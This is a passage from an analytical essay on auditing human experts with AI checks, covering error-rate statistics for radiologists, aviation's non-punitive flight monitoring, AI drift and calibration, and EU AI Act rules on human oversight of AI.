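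The privacy argument is stronger for the public than for officers, because a driver at a traffic stop didn't choose to be recorded. The ACLU raised this concern before the Seattle cancellation, but it also found the cancellation troubling once the phone call became known, so it wasn't objecting just to help the union. *Putting Police Body-Worn Camera Footage to Work*, a civil liberties evaluation of Truleo, recommends independent testing and democratic approval before a department uses such software. Officers have a weaker claim to privacy for what they say to the public on duty, but a fairly strong claim to know that software is reviewing it.

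The umpires had good reason to question QuesTec's accuracy, and doctors have good reason to question the accuracy of AI checks, given the misplaced marks in Warren and colleagues' breast screening study. But these are reasons to have people review the flags, as the umpires' settlement provided, or to buy a better instrument. The umpires' union kept working under computer grading as tracking improved, which suggests accuracy was a real concern and not just a pretext.

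The protesters said less about differences in caseload, but doctors' strongest objection may be that comparing their error counts is unfair when their caseloads differ. Suppose two radiologists each read 1,000 scans a month and miss 30% of the abnormal ones. One works in a clinic where 20 of the scans are abnormal, and the other in an emergency department where 200 are. The first will miss six abnormalities and the second 60, although they are equally skilled.

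Dividing each radiologist's misses by the number of abnormal scans they read would adjust for differences in that number, but not for one radiologist seeing subtler disease than another. Ranking doctors by these rates could therefore penalize those who take the hardest cases. Assigning cases at random would make the comparison fairer, but hospitals have specialists so that they can send them particular cases.

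**False alarms.** The evidence supports this objection too. In the Scottish screening study, fewer than one in 100 of the AI's extra flags led to a cancer diagnosis. Word-based flags for police have the same problem, because an officer reporting a fatal crash also has to use the word "dead". How much this matters depends on how long each flag takes to dismiss and who has to do it. In the Dutch X-ray study, the software company's radiologist dismissed nearly all the flags, which spared the hospitals' own radiologists most of the work.

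## How should AI be used to oversee human decision makers?

AI checks can correct individual decisions and measure how well a whole department performs. They are a poor basis for ranking individual experts, because most experts see too few serious cases in a year. Both the AI and the people whom European law expects to supervise AI need testing by the same standard as the experts.

### Designing the audit

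The expert should record an opinion and the probability that it is right before seeing the AI's output, because errors alone don't show overconfidence. *80% ביטחון, רק 37% הצלחה* (Guetta, 2026) reports that professionals in an Israeli study got only about 37% of difficult X-rays right but remained very confident, and its title puts their confidence at 80%. Counting their errors would have shown only that the X-rays were hard. The gap between confidence and accuracy may be much smaller on ordinary X-rays, since people tend to overestimate their accuracy on hard cases.

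The radiologist should see the AI's output after recording her opinion but before signing the report, so that the patient still benefits from it. This order matters more now that language models explain their advice. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes a chest imaging study, published in August 2026, in which high-quality explanations made readers more likely to accept a model's correct advice but could also lead them to rely on wrong advice.

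Recording every first opinion takes time, and one British hospital in the Articulate Pro study stopped doing it for that reason. A department could record first opinions in a random tenth of sessions and use AI in whatever way works best the rest of the time. Software should choose the sessions so that nobody can avoid an audit on a difficult day.

Adjudicators should then review every disagreement and a random sample of agreements. They should see these cases mixed together, without knowing which judgments came from the human and which from the AI, and be free to call a case indeterminate. Suppose a hospital audits 10,000 scans. Adjudicators review all 400 disagreements, a third of the scans that both the radiologists and the AI classified as abnormal, and a tenth of those that both classified as normal. To estimate the totals, the hospital multiplies the results from the abnormal sample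 by three and those from the normal sample by ten.

| Radiologists' reading | AI's reading | Scans | Reviewed | Disease confirmed | Estimated total with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Abnormal | 300 | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| Abnormal | Normal | 100 | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Abnormal | Abnormal | 300 | 100 | 90 | 270 |
| Normal | Normal | 9,300 | 930 | 2 | 20 |

About 360 patients have the disease and 9,640 don't, so the hospital can score the radiologists and the AI on both kinds of error:

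| | Radiologists | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 30 + 20 = 50 (13.9%) | 40 + 20 = 60 (16.7%) |
| False alarms | 60 + 30 = 90 (0.9%) | 270 + 30 = 300 (3.1%) |

If the hospital had reviewed only the scans that the AI alone called abnormal, it would have found 30 of the radiologists' misses, but none of their false alarms or the AI's misses. Counting both misses and false alarms also guards against experts lowering their miss rate by reporting everything, a shift like the one seen in tennis officials.

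The 20 is the least certain number in the table because it is based on only two confirmed cases. The true figure could be from about 2 to 72, which would put the radiologists' miss rate between 9% and 25%. The hospital can narrow this range by reviewing more of the scans that both the radiologist and the AI called normal but where the radiologist was unsure or the AI's score was just below its threshold. It needs to record each scan's chance of selection and weight the result accordingly.

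We can use the same counts to measure calibration. The radiologists were right on 99.5% of the 9,600 scans they called normal and 77.5% of the 400 they called abnormal. If they felt 99% sure of their normal readings and 90% sure of their abnormal ones, they were underconfident by 0.5 percentage points on the first group and overconfident by 12.5 on the second.

### Why one year cannot rank readers

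A reader who screens 5,000 women a year, at the English rate of nine cancers per 1,000, will see about 45 cancers. If she misses 10% of them, she will average 4.5 misses a year, but the yearly count will vary by chance from one to nine. A colleague who misses 15% will average 6.75, and will also miss between one and nine in 87% of years. In about one year in five, the worse reader will miss fewer cancers than the better one.

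Pooling several years helps slowly. These are the ranges within which chance would put the number of misses about 95% of the time:

| Years pooled | Cancers | Misses by a 10% reader | Misses by a 15% reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 1–9 | 2–12 |
| 5 | 225 | 14–32 | 24–45 |
| 10 | 450 | 33–58 | 53–83 |

A programme would need about 316 cancers, or seven years of work, to have an 80% chance of showing that the reader who misses 15% of cancers falls short of a 10% standard. To show that the two readers differ from each other, it would need nearly 700 cancers from each, which would take 15 years, and their skills would probably have changed by then.

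One year of data is enough to identify a very bad reader. Someone who misses 30% of cancers will miss 13 or 14 a year on average, while someone who misses 10% would miss 13 or more only about once in 3,000 years. But ranking readers by misses would also flag some who were just unlucky. Among 100 readers who all miss 10% of cancers, about three will miss nine or more in a given year, at least twice the expected number.

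A fairer estimate moves each reader's result towards the group's average, and moves it further when there are fewer cases:

estimate = group average + w × (reader's rate − group average)

w = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance due to chance)

Suppose readers' true miss rates have an average of 10% and a standard deviation of 3 points. With 45 cancers a year, chance adds a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the weight on a reader's own miss rate is w = 9 ÷ (9 + 20) = 0.31. A reader who missed nine of 45 cancers (20%) would get an estimate of 13%. If she kept missing 20% for five years, w would rise to 0.69 and the estimate to 17%.

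The programme also needs to compare readers on cases of similar difficulty. Suppose an average reader misses 5% of easy cancers and 20% of hard ones. With 30 easy and 15 hard cancers, that reader would be expected to miss 4.5. With 15 easy and 30 hard ones, the expected number rises to 6.75, a miss rate of 15% despite average skill. If two readers with these caseloads each miss six, the one with more hard cases has done better than expected and the other has done worse. This adjustment works only if the programme can judge difficulty without using the reader's own result. It might use the tumour's size and whether earlier mammograms were available.

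A department's miss rate is much easier to measure than a single reader's. If 20 readers each read 45 cancer cases, the department has 900 in total. If its true miss rate is 10%, the measured rate will usually fall between 8% and 12%.

### Reversal, feedback, retraining and discipline

The evidence that an organisation needs depends on what it intends to do with the results.

| Use | Evidence needed | Main risk |
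|---|---|---|
| Reversing a decision | Good evidence about that case | The correction is wrong |
| Feedback | Outcomes for a representative set of cases, including correct ones | The expert changes her habits without becoming more accurate |
| Retraining | A recurring kind of error | The pattern was chance |
| Discipline | Strong evidence about one person, adjusted for difficulty | An innocent person suffers and colleagues start hiding mistakes |

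Reversing mistaken decisions should come first, because a patient with a missed clot needs treatment however good the radiologist usually is. This requires no estimate of anyone's error rate. Giving experts feedback is also fairly safe when the evidence is imperfect, because they can look at the cases and disagree. Feedback can address confidence as well as error. For example, Wang, Lam and colleagues suggested better-calibrated wording for radiologists' reports.

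Retraining can target a whole department, where patterns appear sooner. If 40 of the department's 90 misses are in the same part of the breast, everyone can practise on such cases without anyone deciding who is the worst reader. Discipline is justified for deliberate misconduct, or when a very high error rate persists after adjustment and independent reviewers confirm it. The difference between 10% and 15% is too small to justify discipline.

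### The precedent from aviation

Aviation has long separated monitoring from punishment. Flight recorders log what an aircraft does, and software searches the data for moments when speed, height or another measurement passed a preset limit. In *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program* (2001), the FAA, the American aviation regulator, promised not to use data from approved monitoring programmes to take enforcement action against airlines or their employees, except for criminal or deliberate acts. The promise binds only the regulator, so airlines and pilots have to agree on how employers may use the data.

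A second rule covers mistakes that people report themselves. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program*, the regulator does not use safety reports filed with NASA in enforcement actions, unless they concern accidents or crimes. These reports and monitoring data complement each other, because a report can explain why something happened but covers only what somebody noticed. Non-punitive monitoring was due to become an international standard for operators of some commercial transport aircraft in January 2005, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's *Wealth of Guidance and Experience Encourage Wider Adoption of FOQA* (2004).

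The best figures on results come from a voluntary programme for business jets and cover unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is, for example, too fast or too high shortly before landing. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that the rate of such approaches fell from 12.8% in 2006 to 4.5% in 2009. Darby (2010), in *Safety in Numbers*, reports a 36% fall in 2009 alone.

This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there was no unmonitored group for comparison and new operators kept joining. If the newcomers were already safer, the average event rate would have fallen without anyone improving. Darby (2013) reports that event rates continued to fall until 2011, but that crews were still failing to abandon landings after unstable approaches. Some of those pilots may have been overconfident about landing safely, but flight recorders don't measure pilots' confidence.

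Pilots also fly in conditions that differ in difficulty. A member of the programme's steering committee told the Flight Safety Foundation that unstable approaches were 20 times as likely in visual conditions as in instrument conditions. A comparison of pilots that ignored this would mostly measure which conditions they flew in.

Hospitals could copy aviation's protection from punishment more easily than its secrecy. The FAA's *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022) keeps monitoring data confidential, which usually does passengers little harm because most flagged flights land safely. But a patient whose cancer was missed needs to know about it.

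### When the checker is wrong or switched off

An AI can also be overconfident. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose chatbots on 50 difficult scans. Qualified radiologists scored 83%, trainees 45% and the best model, GPT-5, 30%. The prompt required one diagnosis with no statement of uncertainty, so the test could measure the models' error but not their overconfidence.

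In its 2026 successor, RadLE 2.0, 16 models rated their confidence on 200 cases and could answer "I don't know". A confident correct answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost as many, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. The benchmark tested chatbots on deliberately hard cases, so the results don't measure the error rates of the specialised products that most hospitals use.

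The scoring may have a flaw that an audit of experts should avoid. If the gains and losses were also equal at lower levels of confidence, a model with a 60% chance of being right would do best by claiming to be certain, because it would win more points than it lost on average. The Brier score removes this incentive. For someone with a 60% chance of being right, the expected penalty is:

claiming 100%: 0.6 × 0² + 0.4 × 1² = 0.40

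claiming 60%: 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a radiology model, says that generative models don't naturally provide a reliable measure of confidence. The model's developers derive one from its internal computations, but the raw figure can be too high, and they say it still needs calibrating on separate cases. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) found that training can help. Before calibration training, the radiology reports that a model rated 10 out of 10 for confidence averaged 0.447 for quality, the same as those it rated eight or higher. Afterwards, the reports rated 10 averaged 0.642 and those rated eight or higher averaged 0.560, though the model gave only 53 reports a 10.

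Researchers are also building mammography software that indicates when its own reading is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports that one such system had a sensitivity of 93% and that 94.6% of its negative results were right. In ordinary screening, more than 99% of women have no cancer, so calling every mammogram normal would be right more than 94.6% of the time. The test set therefore probably contained a much higher proportion of cancers than usual, and the system still needs testing in routine screening.

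An AI checker's accuracy can also change during an audit. Google's chatbot scored 29% on the original RadLE test in August 2025. That November, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reported a score of 51% for the chatbot's successor. New scanners can change how often an AI flags cases, as they probably did when Google's mammography AI first ran at London screening sites.

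A hospital can detect such drift by re-running the AI on a fixed set of known cases and tracking how many scans it flags each week. If it normally flags 6% of 1,000 weekly scans, the count will usually vary by chance between 45 and 75. A count of 110 means something has changed, and a count of zero suggests the software has stopped working.

Wimbledon had no such warning in July 2025, its first year without human line judges. Fendrich (2025), in *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system that replaced*, reports that someone accidentally switched off the electronic line-calling on part of Centre Court for three points. The failure became obvious when a shot by Sonay Kartal landed out and no call came. Her opponent, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova, would have won the game on that point, but the umpire ordered a replay and Kartal won the game. Pavlyuchenkova said the umpire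 told her afterwards that he had thought the ball was out.

The club's chief executive said the system was not AI and that two other officials should have told the umpire it was down. But the design made the failure hard to notice, because the system is also silent when a ball is in. The club responded by removing the operators' ability to switch off ball tracking manually. A hospital could have its software display a signal while running, and could insert a known abnormal scan each day to confirm that the software flags it.

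### Control and appeal

Whoever sets the AI's threshold strongly influences how many errors it finds. A vendor benefits from a long list of errors, and a department under review from a short one. The organisation should therefore fix the threshold and the definition of an error before the audit starts, with the experts' agreement if possible, and choose adjudicators who answer to neither side.

European law gives employers a reason to measure groups instead of individuals. Annex III of the AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) classes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance as high-risk. But the European Commission's *Employment* guidance exempts an AI that looks for bias in past hiring decisions, because the AI uses anonymised data and doesn't assess identifiable recruiters. AI that profiles individuals can't qualify for this exemption under the draft guidelines described in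 Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI*. A hospital that pooled anonymous results might qualify by the same reasoning, though the Commission's example concerns hiring and a medical AI may be high-risk for other reasons.

An expert who disputes a finding should be able to see the case, the AI's marks and the adjudicators' reasons, and ask for a new panel. That panel should also receive some undisputed cases, so its members cannot tell which are appeals. The organisation would then learn how often its adjudicators are wrong overall. Appeals alone cannot show this because people choose which findings to contest. Patients and defendants also need a way to appeal, since they bear the consequences of a wrong correction.

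Since 2026, Wimbledon players have been able to ask for a video review of some of the umpire's judgement calls but not of electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). Barring appeals is reasonable for a system that measures where a ball lands to within millimetres, but it would be a bad rule for an AI that marks possible tumours.

A right of appeal can also exist without any real review. The European Commission describes a ride-hailing platform where an algorithm sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change the result. Few successful appeals could mean that the algorithm is usually right or that nobody reviews the appeals properly. Inserting some known mistakes among the appeals would show which explanation is correct.

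### When people oversee the AI

Most European rules instead expect people to catch the AI's mistakes. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies that supply high-risk AI to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, override its output and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match.

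These duties are not yet in force. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July. They will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 and to AI built into products from August 2028, according to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII* (2026).

Article 14 of the AI Act does not require anyone to measure how often overseers are right. Another article requires organisations to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but a qualified person can still be a poor judge of an AI's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that a warning about automation bias should not be enough, because the law demands "effective" oversight. They add that enforcement will be hard because one bad decision rarely proves automation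 bias, and some questions, such as whether a shortlist is fair, have no agreed right answer.

Experiments suggest that overseers may not reliably catch mistakes. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment with more than 1,300 teachers, who were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes another in which seeing a risk score didn't make people's decisions more accurate, because they anchored on the number.

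Overseers can also do harm by intervening too often. Suppose an AI makes 2,000 decisions and gets 95% right. An overseer corrects 50 of its 100 mistakes but also overturns 3% of its 1,900 correct decisions. This adds 57 new mistakes, so the total rises from 100 to 107. She would reduce the total only if she overturned fewer than 2.6% of the correct decisions. Her work might still be worthwhile if the mistakes she fixes are more serious than those she adds. Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the AI Act names, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that this emphasis could lead overseers to override too often.

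An organisation can measure both failures by adapting the audit. It would plant outputs it knows are wrong among the AI's real ones, ask overseers how sure they are of each decision, and count the mistakes they catch and the correct outputs they wrongly override. It would have to intercept the planted outputs before they affected anyone. Most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), so testing overseers on their real work would also help fill a gap in the research.

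The test should be repeated, because overseers may lose skill once the AI does most of the work. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and loses the ability to spot an omission. The Decoder cites some evidence of this in medicine, from a Polish observational study of doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies. When they worked without it, their detection rate for precancerous growths fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.
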